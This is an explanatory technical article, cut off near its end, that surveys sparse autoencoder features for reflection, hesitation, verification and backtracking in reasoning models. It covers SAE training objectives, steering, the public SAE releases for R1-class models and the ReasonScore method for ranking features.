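# Sparse autoencoder features for reflection and reasoning behaviours in language models

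## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and which reasoning behaviours is it meant to capture?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one. It rewrites each activation, a long list of numbers, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a feature, and some features respond to things a person can name. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mentions one for sycophantic praise in Claude 3 Sonnet. Since 2025, several groups have trained SAEs on models that reason at length before they answer, and have searched the dictionaries for features associated with doubt, checking and changes of approach.

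### Reasoning models and their traces

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. A chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is the text of intermediate steps that a model generates before its answer. Ordinary models produce short chains of thought if the prompt asks for them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which presented the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, described how to get much longer ones through reinforcement learning. The team gave a base model problems with checkable answers and rewarded correct final answers and a fixed format that separates the reasoning from the answer. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

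Over 10,400 training steps, the responses of this first model, R1-Zero, grew longer, and it became common for the model to re-examine its earlier reasoning. In one trace, while solving an equation with nested square roots, it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", then "Let's reevaluate this step-by-step", and starts again from the original equation. DeepSeek counted uses of ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found that the total rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek trained R1 itself with a longer pipeline that added readable example traces and non-reasoning data.

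R1 has 671 billion parameters, which makes it too large for most interpretability work. DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller open models, known as the distilled models, on 800,000 samples curated with R1. They range from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The most important one here is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (R1-Llama-8B), which began as Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. It learned to write "wait" by imitating text, with no reinforcement learning of its own. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) compared five distilled models with five ordinary ones on 100 tasks. The distilled models averaged 27.6 sentences per response, compared with 14.4 for the ordinary models, and a larger share of their sentences expressed uncertainty, tested examples or changed approach.

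### Reflection, hesitation, verification, backtracking

Four behaviours come up again and again in this literature:

- **Reflection** is going back over earlier reasoning steps to reassess them.
- **Hesitation** is expressing doubt or provisional judgement. Some papers call it uncertainty.
- **Verification** is checking a result, for example by a second method or a special case.
- **Backtracking** is abandoning the current line of reasoning and returning to an earlier point or trying another approach.

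Part of the interest in these behaviours comes from *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), which identified verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining (working from the goal to the conditions it requires) as habits that help a model improve under reinforcement learning. Verification and backtracking mattered most on Countdown, a number game. Reflection and hesitation, which are not on that list, come from papers that began with the wording of traces, most notably *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (2026). In that paper, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues sorted the features they found in R1-Llama-8B into uncertainty, exploration and reflection. The title echoes a sentence the model wrote near the end of a trace while they amplified one of its features.

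The papers define backtracking and reflection differently. Suppose a model writes "I dropped a minus sign in the second line, so the root is −3" in its reasoning trace, then continues with the same method. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, would count this as backtracking, because their definition covers spotting a mistake and trying to correct it. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) would too, because its definition includes revisiting earlier stages to correct mistakes. Venhoff and colleagues would not, because the model has not abandoned its approach, and *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) likewise reserves the label for steps that reverse course. Galichin and colleagues would classify the sentence as reflection. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) treats reflection and backtracking as separate behaviours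 and adds confidence as another.

Papers also define verification and hesitation differently. *Apriel-Reasoner* limits verification to checking a result against a known condition, and if the check fails and the model changes direction, the change counts as backtracking. Fang and colleagues require the check to use a different method or specific cases. Venhoff and colleagues have no verification category, though their "example testing" overlaps with it. Their "uncertainty estimation" includes any explicit statement of confidence or uncertainty, even "I'm sure this is right", whereas Galichin and colleagues use uncertainty to mean hesitation and doubt. A "backtracking feature" in one paper and a "reflection feature" in another may therefore be nearly the same thing, and success rates from different papers are hard to compare. All four behaviours also have characteristic words, so a feature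 may track only the wording rather than the behaviour itself.

### The residual stream, and why single neurons are not enough

These activations come from the residual stream. A transformer, the architecture behind these models, turns each token into a vector, called an embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the current vector, computes an output and adds that output to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines the residual stream as this running sum of the embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. In R1-Llama-8B, it is a vector of 4,096 numbers at each token.

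There is little reason to expect one of those numbers to stand for doubt and another for algebra. If you rotated the whole residual stream, and rotated the matrices that read from it and write to it to match, the model would behave identically, so the stream's individual coordinates have no special meaning. Neurons inside a layer are more likely to stand for single concepts, because a non-linear function acts on each of them separately, but they can also respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic.

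The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to represent five input features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity (each feature absent 80% of the time), it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The directions then overlap, so one active feature looks like a slight activation of others. The network can tolerate this interference because features seldom occur together.

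Superposition works much better in high-dimensional spaces, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses a pigeonhole argument to show that when there are more features than neurons, not every feature can have its own neuron. It also states that far fewer features are active at any moment than there are neurons, and that there are far fewer neurons than features in total.

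Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues also trained networks in which only one neuron could fire at a time, which rules superposition out, and still found polysemantic neurons. They explain this with an example in which a single on-off neuron receives one of four equally likely inputs, each of which calls for a different next token. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one input and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training for next-token prediction favours the polysemantic neuron.

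### How a sparse autoencoder works

If concepts are directions and only a few are present at once, one can try to recover them from the activations alone. An SAE does this in two steps. The encoder takes an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries and computes $m$ feature activations, with $m$ much larger than $n$. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

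ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vectors $b$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are learned offsets. Each column $d_i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, so the second equation amounts to

$$x \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, d_i$$

in which most of the $z_i$ are zero. "Feature" here means an entry of this dictionary, with its activation $z_i$ at each token and its fixed direction $d_i$. *Toy Models of Superposition* uses the word for the underlying concept, and some authors call dictionary entries latents.

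The training objective has to push for accurate reconstruction and for few active features together. The older recipe adds an L1 penalty, which charges the network for the total size of its activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i \lVert d_i \rVert_2$$

Galichin and colleagues use this form. The length $\lVert d_i \rVert_2$ is there because the network could otherwise dodge the penalty with tiny activations and very long directions. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps the $K$ largest activations and sets the others to zero:

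$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

The researcher now picks the number of active features directly. Fang and colleagues, for example, set $K = 50$ in a dictionary of 65,536.

Here is a toy case with three dimensions and six features. Let the first three decoder directions be

$$d_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, 1), \quad d_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}(-2, 1, 2), \quad d_3 = \tfrac{1}{3}(1, -2, 2)$$

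and let $d_4$, $d_5$ and $d_6$ be their opposites, $-d_1$, $-d_2$ and $-d_3$. All six have length 1. This is the paired arrangement from the 80% case above with one more dimension. Set the offsets to zero and let the encoder take the dot product of $x$ with each direction. For $x = (5, 2, 4)$ the six dot products are 6, 0, 3, −6, 0 and −3. ReLU removes the negative ones and leaves two active features:

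$$(5, 2, 4) = 6\,d_1 + 3\,d_3 = (4, 4, 2) + (1, -2, 2)$$

Every coordinate of $x$ mixes features 1 and 3, a small example of polysemanticity. The first coordinate is 5, of which 4 comes from feature 1 and 1 from feature 3.

The two methods also give different results on this example. With $K = 1$, TopK keeps only feature 1 and reconstructs $(4, 4, 2)$, with a squared error of 9. With an L1 penalty and $\lambda = 1$, the exact activations give a loss of $0 + 9 = 9$, while activations of 5.5 and 2.5 give a lower loss of $0.5 + 8 = 8.5$. The penalty therefore pushes the network to underestimate both features. Gao and colleagues give this shrinkage as one reason to prefer TopK. Sparsity also matters because features that are present together can partly cancel. If features 1 and 4 were present at strengths 6 and 2, the encoder would return feature 1 at strength 4 and miss feature 4 entirely.

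Neither objective refers to concepts, let alone reflection. Good reconstruction does not guarantee meaningful features either. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every vector perfectly with one active feature per vector and still be of no interest. People name the features afterwards, based on the texts on which a feature is active and on what happens when they intervene on it. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether models are in some basic sense made of such features or the features are a convenient description after the fact.

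### Steering, with and without a dictionary

Intervening usually means steering, that is, changing the activations while the model generates text. Galichin and colleagues add a multiple of the decoder direction:

$$x' = x + \gamma\, f_i^{\max}\, d_i$$

Here $f_i^{\max}$ is the largest activation of feature $i$ in a sample of reasoning text, and $\gamma$ is the steering strength. At $\gamma = 2$, the addition is twice that maximum, whatever the model is writing. Fang and colleagues leave out the maximum and write $x' = x + \alpha d_i$, so their $\alpha$ is not directly comparable to $\gamma$. They lower $\alpha$ from a high value until the output stops repeating itself.

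In the toy case, suppose feature 2 has a maximum of 3. Steering with $\gamma = 2$ adds $6\,d_2 = (-4, 2, 4)$ and turns $(5, 2, 4)$ into $(1, 4, 8)$. The encoder's value for feature 2 becomes 6, and the other two stay the same. Steering with $\gamma = -2$ gives $(9, 0, 0)$. Feature 2 was already at zero, so the subtraction activates its opposite, feature 5. Subtracting a direction is therefore a stronger intervention than setting a feature to zero, which would have changed nothing here. In a real dictionary the directions also overlap, so steering along one changes the values of others.

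Steering does not require an SAE. The simpler rival is the contrastive-mean direction, which Venhoff and colleagues use under the name "difference of means". Let $D_+$ be a set of examples that show a behaviour and $D_-$ a set that do not, and let $a(p)$ be the activation on example $p$. Then

$$u = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{p \in D_+} a(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{p \in D_-} a(p)$$

When they lack clean counterexamples, Venhoff and colleagues use the whole dataset as $D_-$. If a fraction $q$ of the examples shows the behaviour, the difference between the mean activation of those examples and the overall mean is $(1 - q)$ times their difference from the mean of the remaining examples. The resulting vector is therefore shorter but points in the same direction. They then rescale it to the average size of an activation.

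The contrastive-mean direction needs labels from the start. Venhoff and colleagues generated 500 reasoning chains and had GPT-4o annotate the passages by behaviour. The average also picks up anything that tends to accompany the behaviour. Suppose feature 1 in the toy example stands for reflection and feature 3 for hesitation, and they average 6 and 3 in the labelled passages and 0 in the others. The contrastive-mean direction is then $(5, 2, 4)$, which mixes reflection with hesitation. Fang and colleagues raise this objection, arguing that examples which isolate a single strategy are hard to collect.

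Training an SAE requires many activations but no labels. Galichin and colleagues used a billion tokens. Training produces a dictionary of tens of thousands of unnamed features, and someone must still decide which of them relate to reflection. That choice reintroduces human judgement, through a word list, annotated passages or a language model acting as judge, so the advantage over labelled averages is smaller than it first appears.

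### Three benchmarks

Much of the evidence on steering consists of test scores, and three tests recur. AIME 2024 has 30 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school competition in which every answer is a number. MATH-500 has 500 competition-style mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty. GPQA Diamond has 198 doctoral-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

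*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the full-size model scores 79.8% on AIME 2024, 97.3% on MATH-500 and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond. One question is worth 0.2 percentage points on MATH-500, 0.5 on GPQA Diamond and 3.3 on AIME, so a three-point gain on AIME from a single run per question amounts to one more problem solved. If the questions are treated as a random sample, the standard error is about 9 points on AIME and 3.6 on GPQA Diamond for a model that solves half of them, and about 1.1 on MATH-500 for a model that solves 93%. Running two settings on the same questions removes some of that noise, but sampled answers still differ from run to run. DeepSeek reduced this variation by averaging 64 answers per question on AIME and GPQA Diamond.

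## Which autoencoders for R1-class models are public, and what do they contain?

Training an SAE takes so many activations that much of the work on reflection features depends on SAEs that a few groups have shared. These differ in the model, the layer and the training text. The text matters most here, because some groups collected activations on R1's reasoning traces, while others used web pages, which seldom contain phrases like "wait, let me check that".

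### The releases

Llama Scope R1 is a set of SAEs for R1-Llama-8B from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. Neuronpedia, a public website for looking up SAE features, lists a release date of February 2025 and 32,768 features per dictionary (*DeepSeek-R1-Dist-Llama-8B*). The SAEs use JumpReLU, which sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold, so the number of active features can vary from token to token, whereas TopK fixes it. OpenMOSS's *Llama-Scope-R1-Distill* contains three versions, each trained on 800 million tokens. One used general text from the SlimPajama corpus, one used R1's solutions to mathematics problems (OpenR1-Math-220k), and one used an equal mix of the two. The files total 103 GB, the size of 96 such dictionaries in 32-bit numbers, so each version probably covers all 32 layers of the model. qresearch's *SAEs*, a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging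 Face, adds one SAE for layer 19 of R1-Llama-8B and one for layer 48 of the 70-billion-parameter distilled model.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained two SAEs on the full-size R1. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) describes one for general reasoning, based on a dataset the company built and published, and one for mathematics, based on OpenR1-Math. Judging by the file names, both are for layer 37. Goodfire does not give the dictionary size, but the feature numbers run to at least 24,186. Because of R1's size, the company also uploaded databases of the passages on which each feature is most active. On 17 April 2025, Goodfire replaced the file for what it calls the logic SAE because the first upload was wrong, so any results from the earlier file need to be redone.

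The non-profit research group EleutherAI trained SAEs on the smallest distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, using text from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Each SAE has about 65,000 features and reads the output of the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, before the layer adds that output to the residual stream.

Galichin and colleagues trained their SAE on layer 19 of R1-Llama-8B, about 60% of the way through the model. Half of the billion training tokens came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of real chatbot conversations, and half from OpenThoughts-114K, which contains R1's traces on mathematics, science, code and puzzles. On average, 85 of the 65,536 features were active on each token, and the reconstruction explained 84.2% of the variance in the activations. Fang and colleagues used the same mixture of texts to train their SAEs for SAE-Steering,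 but on the last layers of R1-Llama-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, is the largest of the newer releases. It has two autoencoders for each layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 544 in all. It is less useful for studying reflection than its size suggests, because six of the seven are base models, which have not had instruction or reasoning training, and the autoencoders were trained on a sample of Qwen's in-house pretraining data. The team demonstrates the features on language switching, writing style, toxicity and endless repetition.

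He, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe another suite of autoencoders for three instruction-tuned Qwen3 models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained the autoencoders on FineWeb-Edu, and for Qwen3-8B they had covered only layers 0 to 8. They promised to release the weights "in the coming months".

Individual developers have released two more sets. *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders*, by the Hugging Face user dams2005, covers four layers of an open reasoning model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its training data includes general text and instruction data but no dedicated set of reasoning traces. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* has an SAE for each of Qwen3.8-27B's 64 layers, all trained on code. Goodfire has trained an SAE on 3 billion activations from one layer of the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking, but its *Interpretability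 Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* does not offer the SAE for download.

A dash in the table marks a detail that the release notes leave out.

| Release | Model | Layers | Features | Sparsity | Training text | Where to get it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire, general | R1 (671B) | 37 | – | – | Goodfire's own reasoning dataset | Hugging Face: Goodfire/DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37 |
| Goodfire, mathematics | R1 (671B) | 37 | – | – | R1 traces (OpenR1-Math) | Same |
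| OpenMOSS | R1-Llama-8B | Probably all 32 | 32,768 | JumpReLU | General text, R1 traces, or half of each; 800M tokens | Hugging Face: fnlp/Llama-Scope-R1-Distill |
| qresearch | R1-Llama-8B; R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 19; 48 | – | – | – | Hugging Face: qresearch |
| EleutherAI | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Several (MLP output) | About 65,000 | TopK, 32 | General text only | Hugging Face: EleutherAI/sae-DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B-65k |
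| Galichin and colleagues | R1-Llama-8B | 19 | 65,536 | L1 penalty | Half chat, half R1 traces; 1B tokens | GitHub: AIRI-Institute/SAE-Reasoning |
| Fang and colleagues | R1-Llama-8B; Qwen3-8B | Last | 65,536 | TopK, 50 | Chat and R1 traces | GitHub: Peter-Fy/SAE-Steering |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | All | 32K to 128K | TopK, 50 or 100 | In-house pretraining data | Hugging Face: Qwen/qwen-scope |
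| dams2005 | Olmo-3-7B-Think | 7, 15, 23, 31 | 131,072 or 163,840 | TopK, 64 or 128 | General text and instructions; 20M tokens | Hugging Face: dams2005/olmo-3-7b-think-saes |
| *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope* | Qwen3.8-27B | All 64 | 40,960 | TopK, 50 | Code; 110M tokens | Hugging Face |

### What the features respond to

Most features in these dictionaries have nothing to do with reflection. On Neuronpedia, GPT-4o-mini labelled feature 1248 at layer 15 of the traces-only version of Llama Scope R1 "mathematical concepts and equations involving integers and variables". Neuronpedia's label for feature 27841 at layer 21 of the mixed version, written by Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists letters in parentheses, letters joined by plus signs, or the phrase "Association (". This probably means the labelling model found no common pattern. The prompts behind the dashboard for feature 1248 are only 128 tokens long, which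 is enough to see a feature fire on "wait" but often too short to see whether the model then re-examined anything.

Goodfire reports features for behaviours central to reasoning models, such as backtracking. It selects five features from the general reasoning SAE for readers to inspect: 15204, 24186, 18911, 17462 and 12281. A researcher could use the databases to check a supposed backtracking feature by reading the passages that most strongly activate it and counting how often R1 really abandons an approach there, but Goodfire gives no such count. Another feature, 15072, is labelled "Answer Quickly". The published evidence for this label is that R1 spent less time thinking about the meaning of life when Goodfire amplified the feature. Amplifying a feature can have that effect even if the feature isn't always active when R1 is brief without intervention.

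Galichin and colleagues looked at their features more systematically. They used a word-based score to pick 200 candidates, read the top passages for each, and kept 46, or 0.07% of the dictionary. Feature 61104 is active where the model expresses doubt, feature 25953 where it considers other possibilities, and features 4395 and 46691 where it returns to earlier steps.

*Do k-Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Thinking Patterns?* is the one independent exploration of the EleutherAI dictionary. It ran the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 32 grade-school mathematics problems, with at most 400 tokens per answer, and applied the SAE encoder at layers 5, 10 and 20. Three features at layer 10 responded strongly to words that the model uses while thinking. Feature 32456 was among the top features in 28 of the 32 answers, feature 6252 in 14 and feature 31146 in 10. Feature 1038, a top feature in all 32, responded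 to a variety of tokens with no clear connection. The analysis excludes the prompt because its opening special tokens produced much higher activations than anything else.

This is weak evidence for reasoning features, and the author calls the findings preliminary. A TopK encoder with $K = 32$ returns up to 32 active features for any vector, so some features would have ranked highest whatever the input. The project did not measure the same features on ordinary text, where a feature for "okay" or "alright" might be just as active, and it did not steer the model. It also seems to have given the SAE the wrong input. EleutherAI's loading example attaches the SAE to the MLP output, whereas the author describes encoding the model's hidden states, which are the residual stream. An encoder still produces numbers for the wrong kind of vector, but its features may not mean what they meant in training.

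### Why the training text matters

An SAE learns whatever lowers its average error on its training tokens. Suppose, using invented rates, that a model backtracks once in every 500 tokens of its traces, and comparable passages appear once in every 500,000 tokens of web text. Training on 800 million tokens would then provide 1.6 million examples if the tokens came from traces, but 1,600 if they came from web text. With only 1,600 examples, a separate feature for backtracking would barely change the average error, so the SAE would probably leave the pattern out of its reconstruction or merge it into something broader, such as informal speech.

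The model's internal state, as well as its wording, differs between traces and other text. Goodfire found a strong shift in which features were active between R1's prompt, thinking and final answer. An SAE trained without thinking text has to represent it with features learned from other text. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope* reports that further training on code made its SAE worse at reconstructing thinking text. By the developer's measure, the loss was 8.5% after 50 million tokens of code and 16% after another 60 million.

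It also matters who wrote the traces. Researchers can feed finished traces through a model because a transformer computes essentially the same activations for a passage whether it is generating or processing it. But the traces fed to R1-Llama-8B and Qwen3-8B were written by R1, and may differ from what those models would write themselves. The difference is probably small for R1-Llama-8B, which was trained to reason on such traces, but it could be larger for Qwen3-8B. Goodfire's mathematics SAE is the clearest example of an SAE trained on a model's activations for its own reasoning.

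The autoencoders from Galichin and colleagues and from OpenMOSS are also limited by their short training windows of 1,024 tokens. Without steering, R1-Llama-8B writes about 3,900 tokens per problem on MATH-500 and 12,400 on AIME 2024. Within a 1,024-token window, the model cannot attend to a mistake it made 3,000 tokens earlier, so these autoencoders learned little about long-range corrections. dams2005 used windows of up to 8,192 tokens, but the text in them was not reasoning.

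Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025), in *Resa*, compared a general SAE with ones trained on task data, as aids to fine-tuning. They trained an SAE on one reasoning model while it read questions and answers without the steps in between. They then froze the SAE, inserted it into DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and fine-tuned small added weight matrices so that the model's output with the SAE matched its output without it, after which they removed the SAE. The average over six benchmarks rose from 41.2% to 47.3%, close to the source model's 48.2%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same data gave 39.0%. The average was 45.0% with EleutherAI's ready-made SAE and 47.4% with one trained from scratch on the task data. This is consistent with the SAE's training text affecting the result, but the gap is no larger than the variation between neighbouring checkpoints of the source model, which ranged from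 44.4% to 48.0%. *Resa* shows that a whole SAE can be useful in fine-tuning but provides little evidence about any single feature, because the method passes the SAE's entire reconstruction through the model. The paper also counts "reasoning features", defined as features active only on the tags that open and close the thinking section of a prompt. Of the 26 layers, the one with the highest score (49.4%) had no such features, and the one with the most, five, scored 47.7%. Across all 26 layers, the correlation between count and score works out at about −0.2. The paper reports a better match in overall shape, since both counts and scores cluster around three similar depths, but counts between zero and five give weak support for such a fit.

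### What a small or single-layer dictionary can miss

A dictionary of 32,768 features has to cover algebra, grammar, names and code as well as reasoning behaviour. It might therefore use one feature for both verification and backtracking, where a larger dictionary would use two. The Qwen team trained its widest dictionaries, with 128K features, to capture such finer distinctions.

Wider dictionaries also have drawbacks. On attention outputs, He and colleagues found that a dictionary of 65K features preserved the model's performance less reliably than one of 16K with the same number of active features. They suggest two causes, feature splitting and feature absorption. Splitting breaks a general feature into several narrow ones. In absorption, a narrow feature replaces a general one on some of the inputs where the general one should be active. For example, a feature for doubt might not activate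 on "wait" because a separate "wait" feature already covers that word, so counting hesitations with the doubt feature would miss some of the most common ones. A wide dictionary also needs more data. In the final-layer SAE from dams2005, 128 of 163,840 features are active at each of 20 million tokens, so each feature is active about 16,000 times on average, compared with about 1.3 million for Galichin and colleagues.

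The SAE from Galichin et al. leaves 15.8% of the variance in the model's activations unexplained. Variance is an imperfect guide to importance, since a signal for "go back and check" could be small and still determine what the model writes next. He et al. note that variance does not capture how reconstruction errors affect the model's output, so they also measured how much worse the model predicts text when it runs on the reconstruction.

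An autoencoder trained on a single layer can also miss features in other layers. Fang and colleagues compared layers of Qwen3-8B and found few features for reasoning strategies in layers 0 to 11 and many from layer 23 onwards. Their count probably exaggerates the difference, because they looked for features that directly raise the probability of certain words. Early features go through much more processing before the output, so they could contribute to backtracking without promoting any particular word. The group's main dictionaries are trained on the last layer, where the residual stream is one step away from the choice of the next token. Features there can control wording more directly, which makes it harder to tell a feature for backtracking from a feature for the word "alternatively".

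## How does ReasonScore find reflection features from words?

Galichin and colleagues had 65,536 unnamed features from layer 19 of R1-Llama-8B and needed to find the few that might relate to reflection. R1's traces are full of words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", which written solutions seldom contain. The team hypothesised that these words mark the moments when the model hesitates, explores or reassesses, so a feature that is active mainly around them is worth a closer look. ReasonScore is the formula they use to rank features by how concentrated their activity is around these words. They posted the method as a preprint on 24 March 2025, and the AI conference AAAI published the final version a year later.

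### Ten words

OpenThoughts-114K contains reference solutions and R1's traces for the same problems. For each word $w$, the team measured its frequency in both and took the difference:

$$p_{\text{think}}(w) - p_{\text{solution}}(w)$$

Because the problems are the same, topic words such as "triangle" should largely cancel out. The team sorted the words by this difference and kept those above the point where the curve flattens. Their chart shows the top 40.

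Ranking words by the difference in their frequency favours words that are already common. A word that rises from 1% of the text to 1.5% ranks above one that rises from zero to 0.3%, although the second is a much better sign that the text is a trace. R1's chatty style would therefore push everyday words like "I" and "so" up the list. To prevent this, the team excluded words above a set frequency in the Google Books Ngram Corpus, which counts words in millions of digitised books. They then picked ten of the remaining words by hand, choosing some that linguists associate with exploratory talk (conversation in which people work out an idea as they speak) and some they had noticed while reading traces.

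ReasonScore's example words include "perhaps" for uncertainty, "however" for reflection and "alternatively" for exploration. *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18* (2026), a release by the Hugging Face user caiovicentino1, applies ReasonScore to another model using "alternatively", "hmm", "maybe", "wait", "perhaps", "let me", "therefore", "however", "but" and "another". If these are the original ten, selection by hand mattered more than the statistics. "Let me" is two words and cannot appear in a ranking of single words, "therefore" is standard in written solutions, and "but" is among the most common words in any book. The list also lacks "check" and "mistake", both of which DeepSeek included when it counted reflective words during the training of R1-Zero.

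Galichin and colleagues report that ablation experiments, with the same set-up as their benchmark tests, confirm that the ten words play a functional role in reasoning. Wang, Feng and colleagues' results in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* suggest that models can do without some of them. They blocked words such as "wait" and "hmm" during generation and got shorter traces on ten benchmarks. Both sets of experiments test only the words. If blocking "wait" prevents a re-check, writing "wait" helps cause one, but the model may still have no internal feature for reflection.

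### From words to a score

Let $\mu(i, D)$ be the average activation of feature $i$ over a set of tokens $D$. The set $D_R^W$ contains every token in a window around a reasoning word, from two tokens before it to three tokens after. The set $D_{\neg R}^W$ contains all the other tokens. The score is

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu(i, D_R^W)}{\sum_j \mu(j, D_R^W)}\, H_i^{\alpha} \;-\; \frac{\mu(i, D_{\neg R}^W)}{\sum_j \mu(j, D_{\neg R}^W)}$$

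with $\alpha = 0.7$. The first fraction is the feature's share of all activation inside the windows, and the second is its share outside them. $H_i$ is an entropy, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how evenly the feature's activation is spread over the ten words. To compute it, take the feature's average activation in the windows of each word $r_j$ and rescale the ten averages so that they add up to 1:

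$$p_i(r_j) = \frac{\mu(i, D_{r_j}^W)}{\sum_k \mu(i, D_{r_k}^W)}, \qquad H_i = -\frac{1}{\log 10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} p_i(r_j)\log p_i(r_j)$$

Each part of the formula prevents a particular error:

- **Averages instead of totals.** This makes a difference only in the entropy, because the number of tokens cancels out of the two shares. With totals, the most frequent reasoning word would dominate the entropy, and a feature that responds equally to all ten words would seem to be concentrated on that one.
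- **Shares instead of raw activations.** If all activations happened to be larger around "wait", every feature would look like a reasoning feature. Dividing by the sum over all features removes this effect.
- **The subtraction.** A feature that is active everywhere has a large share inside the windows and an equally large one outside, so it scores zero at best.
- **The window.** The team's first formula used only the reasoning words themselves. It would have missed a feature that becomes active just before the model writes "wait", or on the words that follow.
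- **The entropy term.** Without it, a feature that detects a single frequent word could reach the top of the ranking.

The window is short. If each word and punctuation mark in "so x = 4. Wait, let me check" is one token, the window around "Wait" runs from "4" to "me" and excludes "check".

The score depends on how active a feature is as well as how specific it is. Suppose two features are spread evenly over the ten words. One has a share of 0.0005 inside the windows and none outside, so it is perfectly specific and scores 0.0005. The other has 0.003 inside and 0.002 outside, and scores 0.001. A precise feature for something rare, such as abandoning a whole line of argument, can therefore score lower than a strong but rather unspecific one.

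### A worked example

Four example features each have a share of 0.020 inside the windows and 0.002 outside, and differ only in how their activation is spread over the ten words. For the feature spread evenly over two words, the entropy is $\log 2 / \log 10 = 0.301$. Raised to the power $\alpha = 0.7$, this gives 0.432, so the score is $0.020 \times 0.432 - 0.002 = 0.0066$. The table also shows the scores for two other values of $\alpha$.

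| Activation spread evenly over | Entropy | Score, α = 0.3 | Score, α = 0.7 | Score, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten words | 1 | 0.0180 | 0.0180 | 0.0180 |
| Five words | 0.699 | 0.0160 | 0.0136 | 0.0120 |
| Two words | 0.301 | 0.0120 | 0.0066 | 0.0040 |
| One word | 0 | −0.0020 | −0.0020 | −0.0020 |

With $\alpha = 0.7$, a feature that responds to two words needs 2.3 times the window share of a feature that responds evenly across the words to make up for the entropy term. This factor rises to 3.3 with $\alpha = 1$ and falls to 1.4 with $\alpha = 0.3$.

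A feature that responds to one word will rarely have an entropy of exactly zero, because the windows overlap. In "Wait, maybe", the word "wait" is two tokens before "maybe", so it falls in both words' windows. As an invented example, suppose a feature is active only on "wait", and one in twenty windows around each of the other nine words also contains a "wait". Then $p_i$ is 0.69 for "wait" and 0.034 for each of the others, the entropy is 0.57, and the score rises from −0.002 to 0.011. Reasoning words tend to cluster, so the entropy term probably protects less against single-word detectors than the table suggests. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a feature that mainly detects "wait" as its example of how a feature can rank highly without representing reflection.

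### From 200 candidates to 46

Galichin and colleagues computed the scores on 10 million tokens of OpenThoughts-114K and kept the top 0.3%, which gave them 200 features. For each one, they looked at passages in which the feature is active and at its effect on the logits, the scores from which the model computes the probability of each possible next token. They kept a feature if it met three criteria:

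1. When the feature is active, the relevant concept is reliably present in the text.
2. The feature is active in a variety of reasoning tasks.
3. The feature affects interpretable logits that correspond to reasoning processes.

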